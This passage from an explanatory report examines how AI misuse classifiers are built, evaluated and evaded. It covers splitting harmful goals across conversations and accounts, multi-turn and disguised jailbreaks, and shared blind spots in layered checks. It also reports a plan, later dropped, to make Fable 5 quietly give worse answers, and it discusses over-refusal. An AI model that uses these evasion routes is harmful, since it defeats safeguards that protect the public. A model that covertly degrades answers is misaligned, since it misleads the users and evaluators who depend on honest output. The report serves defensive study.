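Here *s* is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, and *τ* is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity count. *Z* is the sum of the same exponential over the matching pair and every mismatched pair. A mismatched pair combines one of the two questions with a question from another goal. The loss is small only when the questions in the matching pair are much more similar than those in the mismatched pairs.

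Suppose the matching pair has a similarity of 0.6, a single mismatched pair has 0.7, and *τ* is 0.1. The fraction is e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁷), or 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. If training raises the first similarity to 0.8 and lowers the second to 0.4, the fraction becomes 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02. In a real training step, the loss compares each matching pair with 1,020 mismatched pairs, four times as many as in the usual version of this method.

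The main training data came from the sequential monitor paper discussed in the previous section. It contained 1,548 goals, half of them harmless, so the retriever had to learn to group questions by purpose and not just by how dangerous they sound. Liao and colleagues added 600 harmful goals and three rewordings of each original question.

They tested the retriever on 2,005 questions from 334 goals that were not in its training data. They also had a model reword each question so that the retriever couldn't rely on shared phrases. For each question, the five nearest questions included, on average, 50% of the others that served the same goal. The figure was 40% for MiniLM before this training and 44% for the best of three much larger embedding models.

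A provider would have to search among far more unrelated messages. Liao and colleagues added 50,000 messages from real chats and used the questions in their original wording this time. The nearest result still came from the right goal for 95.7% of the questions. Ordinary chat evidently interferes little with the search, but adding just five lookalikes per question, close in meaning but serving other goals, reduced the figure to 77.2%. In the hardest version of the test, the five retrievers found a correct nearest match for 88–96% of harmless questions but only 51–62% of harmful ones. A large provider's records would contain many more lookalikes than these tests did.

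### Judging the group

A guard model then receives the new question and the retrieved ones. Liao and colleagues used general-purpose models without further training and gave each three worked examples. The guard has to state the most likely task behind the questions, then label that task harmful or harmless. It is instructed to answer "harmless" if the questions seem unrelated, because the retriever will often return unrelated questions.

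The table shows results on the reworded test questions, of which 1,102 served harmful goals and 903 harmless ones, with five questions retrieved for each. The oracle is a comparison no operator could deploy. It skips the search and gives the guard up to five other questions, chosen at random from those that serve the same goal. The oracle's false-positive rates follow from its published precision and recall.

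| Guard | Recall, trained retriever | Recall, oracle | False positives, trained retriever | False positives, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 73.4% | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.1% | 76.8% | 8.6% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.5% | 62.3% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5% | 77.5% | 9.0% | 5.1% |

Llama 3.1 8B caught 843 of the 1,102 harmful questions and wrongly flagged 81 of the 903 harmless ones. With perfect retrieval, it would have caught about 11 more harmful questions and flagged about 35 fewer harmless ones. So the retriever's mistakes mainly cause false alarms, presumably by combining questions that don't belong together.

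Liao and colleagues conclude that retrieval is "the dominant lever" in this defence, and Llama's recall did rise from 50% with one retrieved question to 77% with five. But the average goal in the test had only six questions, so with the oracle the guard often had nearly the whole set and still missed more than a fifth of the harmful cases. A better retriever can't fix that, because the guard still has to recognise the goal, and some of these goals may be hard to recognise even from all their parts.

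The comparison also lacks a test of each guard on the new question alone, so it isn't clear how much the first retrieved question adds. Training the retriever did help. With the original MiniLM, Llama's recall was 69%, at a false-positive rate of about 7%.

A false-alarm rate of 9% would be far too high for blocking messages. If one message in 10,000 served a harmful goal, then in a million messages the system would catch about 76 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 90,000 harmless ones. Ordinary messages would probably cause fewer false alarms than these test questions, but even a hundredth of that rate would flag about 900 harmless messages. Liao and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to decide what to examine more closely, not as a complete defence.

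The operator also has to decide whose messages to search. The test pooled all the questions regardless of who asked them. An operator that did the same could find a goal divided among several accounts, but it might also combine one person's question with strangers' questions and infer a plot that nobody had. Searching only one account's history avoids this mistake but misses anything the same person asked from another account.

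### The operation against about 50 organisations

Real attackers already divide their work. Anthropic's September threat report describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A check on individual requests would have covered only fragments of the attack.

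The case is good evidence that the problem exists, but not that it is common. Anthropic describes the report's cases as its most notable ones and says they aren't typical of misuse. Liao and colleagues make no claim about how often people divide harmful goals across conversations, because finding out would require private records they don't have.

Anthropic used this kind of misuse to justify keeping more data. Many business customers had zero data retention, which means the provider discards requests and replies after analysing them. In June 2026, the 30-day retention rule mentioned earlier ended this arrangement for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The change didn't affect people on consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the company can't link activity across sessions and accounts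 if it discards each interaction immediately. This is hard to dispute, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic never argued for 30 days in particular.

The operation against 50 organisations doesn't directly support the June rule either. Anthropic says none of the misuse in its threat report involved Fable or Mythos-class models, except one case of copying a model's abilities. The attackers therefore used models the new rule didn't cover.

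### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Banks, law firms and other regulated businesses often couldn't accept the June rule, because they would have had to notify their own customers and change contracts before Anthropic could store their data. Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) with more than 100 customers and opened it as a public beta on 23 November 2026. With EFS, the customer stores the records in its own cloud account and controls the encryption keys.

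Anthropic's software scans the records for patterns across requests. It looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, for AI agents that do more than their users intended, and for signs of stolen credentials. Someone who has stolen a company's access key can send requests that each look normal, so a change in the overall pattern may be the only clue. Jon Turow of Anthropic told Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, that the software does occasional 15-minute scans and that customers must still keep the data for 30 days. These scans are too infrequent to stop a reply as the model writes it, so they supplement the real-time classifiers.

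When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the alert lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no requests or replies.

| Who | Access to stored requests and replies | What they learn from an alert |
|---|---|---|
| The monitoring software | Reads them automatically | Creates the alert |
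| The customer's security team | Controls storage and keys | Type of harm, status, transcript identifiers |
| Anthropic's staff | None | That a case exists, with some metadata |

The security team's options after that are less clear. Abdullahi writes that the team reviews the flagged transcripts. But Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to the beta's documentation, the customer's own staff can't read the stored safety records directly. Both accounts could be right if customers look up the identifiers in their own logs, though a customer without such logs would have little to investigate.

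This arrangement suits some threats better than others. A company whose credentials have been stolen has every reason to act on an alert, but if the company itself is misusing the model, the alert goes to the people responsible. Anthropic also learns that a case exists, but must decide what to do without reading the evidence. Help Net Security notes that customers must also find staff to handle the alerts. A bank's security team may know a lot about stolen passwords but nothing about viruses.

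Exame reports that the beta covers requests sent through Anthropic's main API but doesn't automatically cover data that other features store, including sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. Those sessions may be long and split into many tasks, the kind of activity EFS is for.

Anthropic's September announcement gives no detection rate or false-positive rate. Diario TI's *Anthropic lanza EFS* observed at the time that both would need testing at a larger scale. The announcement also doesn't explain how EFS links related requests, so the results from Liao and colleagues can't substitute for a test of EFS itself.

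In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing a similar approach called Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined signal without the underlying text. Customers can store the data themselves or let OpenAI store it under keys they control.

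### Other accounts, other providers and open models

Anthropic acts against whole accounts as well as single requests. It banned the 832 accounts it studied for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. But a banned user can open another account, and a careful user can use several from the start.

Providers can sometimes link accounts. Mediafax's *Hackerii lasă AI-ul să lucreze în locul lor* reports Anthropic's allegation that operators associated with Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, or about 43,000 per account. Activity on that scale leaves patterns in timing and volume, but someone who asks six questions from three accounts leaves almost none.

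EFS may make it harder to connect the parts. Anthropic originally argued that keeping data would let it link activity across accounts. If each customer's records stay in separate storage under separate keys, the software can presumably compare accounts within one company but not the contents of two companies' records. If an attacker used stolen credentials from both companies, each company's records would show only part of the activity.

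Providers don't have each other's records, so when someone divides a harmful goal between two companies' assistants, neither company can see the whole of it. Anthropic shares intelligence about the operations it disrupts with authorities and other companies. This can help another provider recognise an attacker, but only after someone has detected them. Routinely matching users' requests between providers could find more of these attackers, but it would intrude much more on users' privacy.

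Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, which leaves no record with any provider. Six of the eight models in the experiment by Liao and colleagues were open-weight, and the researchers ran them on their own machines. Someone can ask such a model the most revealing questions and ask a monitored assistant only the rest. Monitoring can therefore prevent only the harm that depends on help open models can't give. At present, that might include help with the hardest parts of a cyberattack, but whenever a stronger open model appears, there is less that open models can't do.

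### The privacy cost

The case for keeping records is strongest when the customer is also a likely victim. Companies have long monitored their own staff for insider threats, and Anthropic says its customers now want help doing the same for AI agents. EFS provides that help without letting another company's employees read confidential material. A successful attack may also do lasting damage, while the records are kept only for a limited time.

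The case against keeping a person's history starts with how much more it reveals than any one message. A year of a nurse's questions about work, health, money and family reveals far more about her than a single question about overdoses. Liao and colleagues list consent, access control and auditing among the problems that anyone deploying their method would have to solve. Moving the records to the customer's cloud doesn't solve all of them. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* notes that zero data retention leaves some data-protection and sovereignty requirements unmet. Employees may also not feel that their conversations are private if their employer stores them.

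The protection is also uneven, because large customers had the bargaining power to get better terms. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, the June rule still applies to subscribers outside the enterprise programme who use Mythos-class models. A person with an ordinary subscription can't hold their own keys or keep Anthropic's staff out of their transcripts, as a bank can. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes both automated systems and human review for its deployed models.

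Nobody outside the providers yet knows how much harm this monitoring prevents. Providers that already keep such records could publish how many cases they found only by linking conversations, and how many of their alerts were false, without revealing what anyone wrote.

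## How well do these classifiers work, and how is that measured?

The share of a classifier's flags that are false depends largely on how rare harmful conversations are. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are harmful, and a classifier has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. It would flag 90 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

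The share of conversations that are harmful is the base rate, *π*. With recall *R* and false-positive rate *F*, precision is

*P* = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

When harmful requests are rare, precision depends far more on the false-positive rate than on recall. In this example, perfect recall would raise precision only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%.

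This doesn't show up on a benchmark in which half the requests are harmful. The table compares two hypothetical guards on such a benchmark and on the million conversations.

| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 97% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 3% |
| F1 on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Harmful conversations flagged in the million | 90 | 97 |
| Harmless conversations flagged in the million | 1,000 | 30,000 |
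| F1 on the million | 0.15 | 0.006 |

Guard B scores higher on the benchmark, but in real use it would flag 29,000 more harmless conversations to catch seven more harmful ones. Comparing the classifiers' recall at the same false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, avoids this misleading ranking.

Measuring a rate that low takes a lot of harmless text. If a guard flags none of *n* harmless texts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. A guard that flags none of the 250 harmless questions in XSTest could therefore still have a false-positive rate of 1.2%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator would need about 3,000 texts with no false alarms, and the texts would have to resemble the operator's own traffic.

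*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives results at a fixed false-positive rate. The method, which Anthropic has used since June 2026, adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, and Claude then writes a brief safety assessment of the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

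The 78% was measured against labels from another classifier, which also makes mistakes, so it isn't recall in the usual sense. If the stronger classifier caught 80% of harmful conversations, and self-assessment caught 78% of those, self-assessment would have caught between 62% and 82% of all harmful conversations, depending on how many it caught of those the stronger classifier missed.

A false-positive rate of 1% would mean about 10,000 false alarms in a million conversations. That is far too many for a system that blocks people, but self-assessment only marks conversations for further investigation, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. Each assessment includes a priority score, so reviewers can start with the most serious cases.

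### What the test requests look like

Recall depends on which harmful requests the evaluator chooses. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) examines AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that researchers often use to test assistants. The requests rely heavily on what Golchin and Wetter call "triggering cues", which are words and phrases with openly negative or sensitive associations. When they removed these cues, the average attack success rate on AdvBench rose from 3.86% to 87.54% across ten models.

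Golchin and Wetter argue that even unskilled attackers rarely write so bluntly. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from the datasets rather than records of real attacks. The rise in success also depends on whether the altered requests kept the original intent, and on how a language model rated the answers. Both work at Labelbox, which sells data to AI developers, so they have an interest in finding fault with free datasets.

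They tested assistants rather than guards, but Karne's experiment, described at the start, found much the same problem in guards. A high score on AdvBench is therefore good evidence that a guard catches blunt requests, but weak evidence that it catches less blunt ones.

AdvBench also has only 520 requests, and over 45% of them are nearly identical to another request in the set. At a looser threshold for similarity, only about 11% of the requests are unique, compared with nearly 94% in a sample of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

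Repetition among test requests makes a score look more precise than it is. If a guard catches 90% of 520 unrelated requests, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. If the 520 requests contain only as much information as 60 unrelated ones, the margin grows to about 7.6 points, larger than many of the gaps between competing guards.

Adding benchmarks helps less than one might expect, because they also overlap. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks at the UK's AI Security Institute. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, uses the pattern of answers to estimate both the properties of each question, such as its difficulty, and the underlying traits of whoever answers.

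Three traits accounted for most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. A developer can therefore improve a model's scores on several benchmarks at once just by making it refuse more. For several benchmarks, about ten questions were enough to estimate a model's full score when each was chosen based on the model's earlier answers.

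Developers have also been largely free to choose which results to publish. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and others had used only 12 to evaluate leading models by March 2024. It adopted five benchmarks, including XSTest, for a standard comparison of 24 models.

### Testers who adapt

With a fixed test set, every guard gets the same questions, anyone can repeat the test, and a developer can quickly find out if a new version has become worse. But it doesn't test what happens when someone rewords a blocked request and tries again.

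An attack's success rate means little without the number of attempts. An attack that works 3% of the time has a 26% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and a 95% chance in 100. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker can learn from each failure, as happened in the test of TurnGate.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The tracker reports the share of attacks that succeed within 15 attempts when they are hidden in material that a model processes. It also shows that models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

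Testing with people who adapt their attacks has its own problems. No two groups of testers have the same skills, and testers may get past a strong system so rarely that nobody can rank it reliably, as happened with Anthropic's four systems. The results may also not apply elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of a test.

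Fixed tests can rank systems usefully even if they predict the wrong failure rates. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of whether models respect warnings. Some models respected them more often in real use than in comparable test cases, perhaps because of how they interpreted the test's purpose. But models that did better on the test generally did better in real use. The study is about how assistants behave, so it is only indirect evidence about classifiers.

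#### Longer conversations

A test can also miss harm by ending too early, since an assistant may handle the first message well and the fifth badly. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" and criticises single-prompt tests. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's reason, that people extract harmful information through gradual escalation.

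Anthropic recommends having another model play the user and respond to whatever the assistant writes. According to Business Standard, the assistant fails the whole conversation if it gives one inappropriate reply. This rule makes sense because one harmful answer can be enough to cause harm, but it makes scores depend on conversation length. If an assistant had an independent 2% chance of mishandling each reply, it would fail 18% of conversations with ten replies and 33% of those with twenty. Results are therefore only comparable between conversations of similar length.

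In Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026), attacks spread over several turns sometimes succeeded against every leading model tested. The lowest success rate was 7.89%, for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Cisco also found that Gemini 3 Pro did well on single messages but much worse over several turns. Switching on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the multi-turn rate from 88.30% to 43.47% on the same test questions, so a published rate can be badly wrong for an operator who uses different settings. Cisco sells security products, and several of these models are now old, so the size of the problem in current models is uncertain.

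### When annotators disagree about the right answer

Every figure so far depends on labels that divide requests into harmful and harmless. Evaluators usually check these labels by having two people judge the same requests, but their rate of agreement can be misleading. If two annotators each label five of 100 requests harmful, and never choose the same request, they still agree on 90.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

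*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave out as many harmful labels as before, but at random. For the two annotators above, *p*ₑ is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is −0.05. Their agreement is slightly worse than chance because they never labeled the same request harmful.

Ferrao and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.55 for the annotators of AIMS, the dataset of difficult requests with human descriptions of their goals, using the 225 requests that more than one person had annotated. If the annotators called about half the requests harmful, the agreement expected by chance (*p*ₑ) is 0.5, and they agreed on about 78% of requests. On the original four-point scale, most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. When the scale is reduced to two labels, two people who were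 both unsure appear to disagree completely if one leaned towards safe and the other towards harmful.

Suppose that each request has a true label, and that two annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate *e*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.775

which gives an *e* of about 0.13. If the test used one annotator's labels, a perfect classifier would then have a measured accuracy of only 87%. A classifier that scored 95% would have learned the annotators' mistakes along with their good judgements, and the benchmark would rank it above the perfect one.

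The comparison with older labels has an even larger effect. AIMS labels matched those in WildGuardMix for only 72% of requests, so a classifier that reproduced the AIMS labels exactly would be only 72% accurate on those requests when measured against the WildGuardMix labels. The two sets of labels would probably disagree less across all of WildGuardMix, because Ferrao and colleagues chose requests that confused classifiers trained on its labels, and a wrong label is one reason a request might confuse such a classifier.

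Wrong labels matter most at the low false-positive rates that operators need. If 0.5% of the texts labeled harmless in a test are actually harmful, a perfect classifier will flag them and get a measured false-positive rate of 0.5%, five times the rate in the opening example. Evaluators therefore have to check individual false alarms by hand before they can trust a very low rate.

Using a model to assign labels or grade answers doesn't remove the disagreement. In a study by Ferrao and colleagues, a model that judged descriptions of goals agreed with an expert nearly as often as two humans agreed with each other. The gap is wider when measured by kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, here about 50%. Kappa was 0.48 for the model and the expert, and 0.60 for the two humans. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that model graders may prefer longer answers, or rate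 a harmful answer as safe because it includes a warning.

### Specialised guards against general models

The French research centre CeSIA tested whether companies would do better to buy a specialised guard or ask a general-purpose model whether a request was harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) describes the centre's benchmark, BELLS, which sorts requests by how harmful they are (benign, borderline or harmful) and by whether they are plain or inside a jailbreak. It contains 990 plain requests, split equally between the three levels of harm, and over 5,000 disguised versions.

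Varying harm and disguise separately in the test requests shows which of the two a guard detects. Several specialised guards detected disguise rather than harm. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the undisguised harmful requests in some of the most dangerous categories, such as malware and weapons of mass destruction. Some guards flagged anything in a familiar jailbreak format, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. General models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, given only a one-line instruction to classify the request, did better overall than every specialised guard.

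CeSIA ranked the systems with a single score:

score = 0.25 × (recall on disguised requests) + 0.25 × (recall on plain requests) + 0.5 × (1 − false-positive rate)

A guard scores 0.5 if it flags everything or nothing. But a guard that flags every disguised request and no plain ones scores 0.75, because the false-positive rate covers only plain harmless requests. CeSIA left out disguised harmless requests because a disguise makes even a harmless request ambiguous. This concern is reasonable, but the score therefore doesn't penalise a guard for flagging disguised harmless requests, as in the hot chocolate example. The false-positive rate is also measured on only 330 requests, too few to establish a rate much below 1%.

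The comparison was somewhat unfair to LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, because they specialise in detecting jailbreaks and similar attacks, and plain requests were partly outside that task. CeSIA replies that an operator needs protection against both, which is true, though an operator could combine two products. The study covered only a handful of guards and none of the leading AI companies' internal systems, which outsiders couldn't test.

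Results from 2026 support part of the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment improves as Claude becomes more capable, because the same model holds the conversation and judges it. The judge is therefore as capable as the assistant, though a disguise that fools the model during the conversation may also fool it during the assessment. In African languages, too, commercial general-purpose models did much better than most guards.

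But a capable model with a short instruction is no longer clearly the best option. Ferrao and colleagues' trained 8-billion-parameter intent classifier did slightly better on average than GPT-5.4, and Sharma and colleagues' trained classifiers had already beaten a larger model that only followed instructions. These classifiers are language models, so they benefit from general ability as well as training. The guards that did worst in BELLS mostly recognised surface patterns, and the 2026 results suggest this hurt them more than being specialised did.

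Another objection to using general models, raised by a reader of the CeSIA post, was that having a model monitor itself roughly doubles the computation. Zhang and colleagues avoid most of the extra computation because the system has already processed and stored the conversation, so the assessment needs only a short instruction and a few words of output.

BELLS also found that a model's response to a request can contradict its own classification of that request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this on about 30% of prompts, either answering ones it had classified as harmful or refusing ones it had classified as benign. Mistral Large did it on more than half. A model can therefore be useful as a monitor even when its own refusals are unreliable, as long as the system acts on the model's classification.

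### Over-blocking as a measured cost

Anthropic recommends measuring harmful compliance and unnecessary refusal together, and in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* it asks for the same in research it funds. The simplest test of a safeguard, counting how often it stops harmful requests, would give a perfect score to a system that refused everything. Ryan quotes Anthropic's example of a conversation about suicide, where "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". Such a refusal would improve the score on a test of refusals while leaving a person without support or a referral to human help.

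Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that does this for 56 models. The index combines five evaluations and pairs harmful requests with harmless ones about the same type of harm. Its formula gives refusals more weight than answers because, according to Artificial Analysis, the harms are so serious. The index covers only harms that almost everybody condemns, which should make its labels more reliable than those in AIMS. But it leaves out many of the requests that people disagree about, where over-blocking is hardest to avoid.

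For the index, Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, which may include separate classifiers, and tests open-weight models without any. This is realistic, because someone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out. But a gap between a commercial model and an open-weight model may come from the classifiers rather than the models.

XSTest measures over-blocking with questions chosen to cause it, so its rates don't estimate how often ordinary users are wrongly blocked. The test is useful for finding guards that react to alarming words, but it has been public since 2023, and developers may train on its questions or similar ones. HaloGuard's training pairs, for example, follow the same idea. A recent guard's good score may therefore be partly due to training on such questions.

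To decide whether better recall is worth more false alarms, an operator has to put a cost on both. If a missed harmful conversation costs *H* and a wrongly blocked one costs *B*, the expected cost per conversation is

*C* = *π*(1 − *R*)*H* + (1 − *π*)*FB*

Of the two guards at the start of this section, Guard B is the better choice only if *H* is more than about 4,100 times *B*. That ratio varies so much between subjects that Guard B can be the better choice for one subject and the worse choice for another, so a single benchmark score can't show which guard is better for every subject.

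The average refusal rate also doesn't show whether refusals are concentrated among certain users, such as biologists. Anthropic's latest classifiers refused 0.05% of real traffic. If 1% of conversations were about biology, and all the refusals fell on harmless ones among them, the classifiers would refuse about one biology conversation in 20 and no others.

Complaints can reveal mistakes that are missing from a test set, but only a sample of real traffic can show how often those mistakes happen. The complaints about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 are an example. The protein question from Understanding AI showed that the filters could fail on something basic, but not how often they did. Anthropic acknowledged the false alarms and said it was working to reduce them.

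Users also can't complain about restrictions they don't notice. At launch, Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 give subtly worse answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing leading AI models, without telling the user. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and critics feared that it would prevent academics from benchmarking the model properly. Within about a day, Anthropic agreed to switch such users openly to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Under the original plan, outside testers counting refusals would have recorded the weakened replies as ordinary answers, and a researcher might have concluded that the model was bad at the task.

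## Why do combined disguises still get through?

Operators run several checks because any single check misses some harmful requests. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of them. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same harmful request only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three miss the same 10%, the second and third checks catch nothing that the first one missed.

Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. Let *c* be the share of harmful requests in a blind spot common to all the checks, and suppose each check misses the remaining requests independently at a rate *m*. Each check then misses *c* + (1 − *c*)*m* of all harmful requests, and *n* checks together miss

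*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*ⁿ

The table keeps each check's own miss rate at 10% and varies only the size of the shared blind spot.

| Shared blind spot | Missed by all of three checks | Missed by all of six checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 1.07% | 1.00% |
| 2% | 2.05% | 2.00% |
| 5% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

With a shared blind spot of 1%, three checks miss about eleven times as many requests as they would if their errors were independent, and doubling the number of checks barely helps. Testing the checks one at a time wouldn't reveal this, because every check in the table misses 10%. The operator has to record which requests each check misses and count how many of those misses overlap.

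The table's figures also depend on harmful requests arriving in the same mix as in a test, but an attacker looks for the blind spot. If each randomly chosen disguise had a 1% chance of falling in the blind spot, an attacker would have an even chance of finding one that works within 69 attempts. The same disguise would then keep working, so nearly all of that person's later requests would get through, although the system's measured miss rate would still be about 1%. A chance miss outside the blind spot is much less useful to an attacker, because it may not happen again.

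Checks can share a blind spot because their developers used the same base model, datasets or labels, even if the checks work very differently. The linear probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses the protected model's activations, while the classifier behind it reads text. But Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on labels from another classifier, built on Claude Sonnet 4. If that classifier labelled a disguised harmful exchange as harmless, the probe learned the same error. The probe's errors were still more independent than those of a second text classifier, so a different kind of access helps even when the labels have a common source.

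The assistant's own refusals are also a check, but they can overlap with the guard's. Karne found, for example, that safety monitors mostly catch what the model already refuses. A guard with 90% recall adds little protection if the 10% it misses includes most of the harmful requests that the assistant would answer.

### When each check is right about what it reads

A disguise can also get through without any check making a mistake. If a harmful purpose is apparent only from three pieces of information together, and three checks have one piece each, each check can correctly classify its piece as harmless. A more capable model in place of any of the three would classify that piece the same way.

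Better training or a different kind of classifier can shrink a blind spot, but addressing a partial view requires bringing the pieces together, with the storage and privacy drawbacks described earlier. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are an attempt to bring those pieces together.

A request that combines two disguises can get through even when the system has a check that copes well with each one. Catching it takes a single check that can handle both disguises together, and the system may not have one. The operator's test results would still show that each disguise was covered.

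Combined disguises are hard to test because there are so many of them. With 60 framings, 20 encodings and 50 languages, there are 130 disguises to test separately, but 60,000 ways to combine one of each. At 100 test requests each, the separate disguises need 13,000 requests and the combinations need six million. Developers can only sample the combinations, as HaloGuard's developers did for training, so a measured miss rate applies only to the combinations in the sample, and an attacker can use others.

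Layers also protect only the traffic they run on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such gap. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer. The company later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the affected conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from planned red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Employees reviewed those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts and found no clear misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use.

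Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The review supports this, but it is weakest for the flagged transcripts from red-teaming exercises, where an infiltrator would most likely have been. By subtraction, there were about 378 of these, and a random sample of 30 could easily miss a few bad ones. The search also relied on a single model, so it would have missed anything that model can't recognise.

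### What a disguise costs the attacker

Disguises often make the protected model's answers worse, because the model has to handle the disguise and the question at once. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions with four possible answers each. The questions are harmless, so the test shows how a disguise affects the model's ability, separately from whether it refuses.

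| Claude Opus 4 | Correct answers | Points above guessing (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 74.2% | 49.2 |
| First disguise | 32.3% | 7.3 |
| Second disguise | 49% | 24 |

The first disguise removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half. With 198 questions, the margin of error on each disguised score is about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap between the two scores.

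That gap matters more to a defender than the average loss does, because attackers can choose the disguise that reduces the model's ability least. The variation concerns Cunningham and colleagues because they think it suggests that attackers can probably develop disguises that get past the safeguards and preserve more of that ability. Testing two disguises can't establish the smallest possible loss, and someone may already have found a disguise that causes less.

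The loss of accuracy matters most in long projects, and much less to someone who needs only one answer. If a project needed correct answers to ten questions as hard as these, and errors were independent, the model would get all ten right about 5% of the time without a disguise and 0.08% of the time under the milder one. The real difference would be smaller, because attackers can ask again or check answers elsewhere, and many steps in a project are easier than a GPQA question.

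Evidence from successful jailbreaks is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers safeguards for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. It includes results from a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, in which a model graded each answer by how many expected details it contained. On seven of the questions, successful jailbreaks averaged between 59% and 75% of an unguarded model's score. On the remaining question, they scored 4.8, slightly above the unguarded model's 4.4, although the report describes the unguarded scores as "consistently much higher".

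But participants moved on to the next question as soon as an answer passed. On six of the eight questions, the average jailbreak score was within 0.2 of the passing score, so the average mostly reflects the passing score Anthropic chose. Anthropic concedes that this probably explains much of the difference. The GPQA test is better evidence because nobody had a reason to stop early.

Stronger models may well lose less, since a disguise that takes them less effort should leave more of their ability for the question. There doesn't seem to be a published measurement of this. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, and current models are far more capable. A developer could apply the same two disguises to each new model and compare the losses, though the newest models would need harder questions than GPQA's. If the loss is shrinking, operators are gradually losing an incidental protection.

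### What theory rules out

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether any filter could close these gaps completely. Their paper, *LLM Censorship*, gives two theoretical results about filters that judge a text by its meaning.

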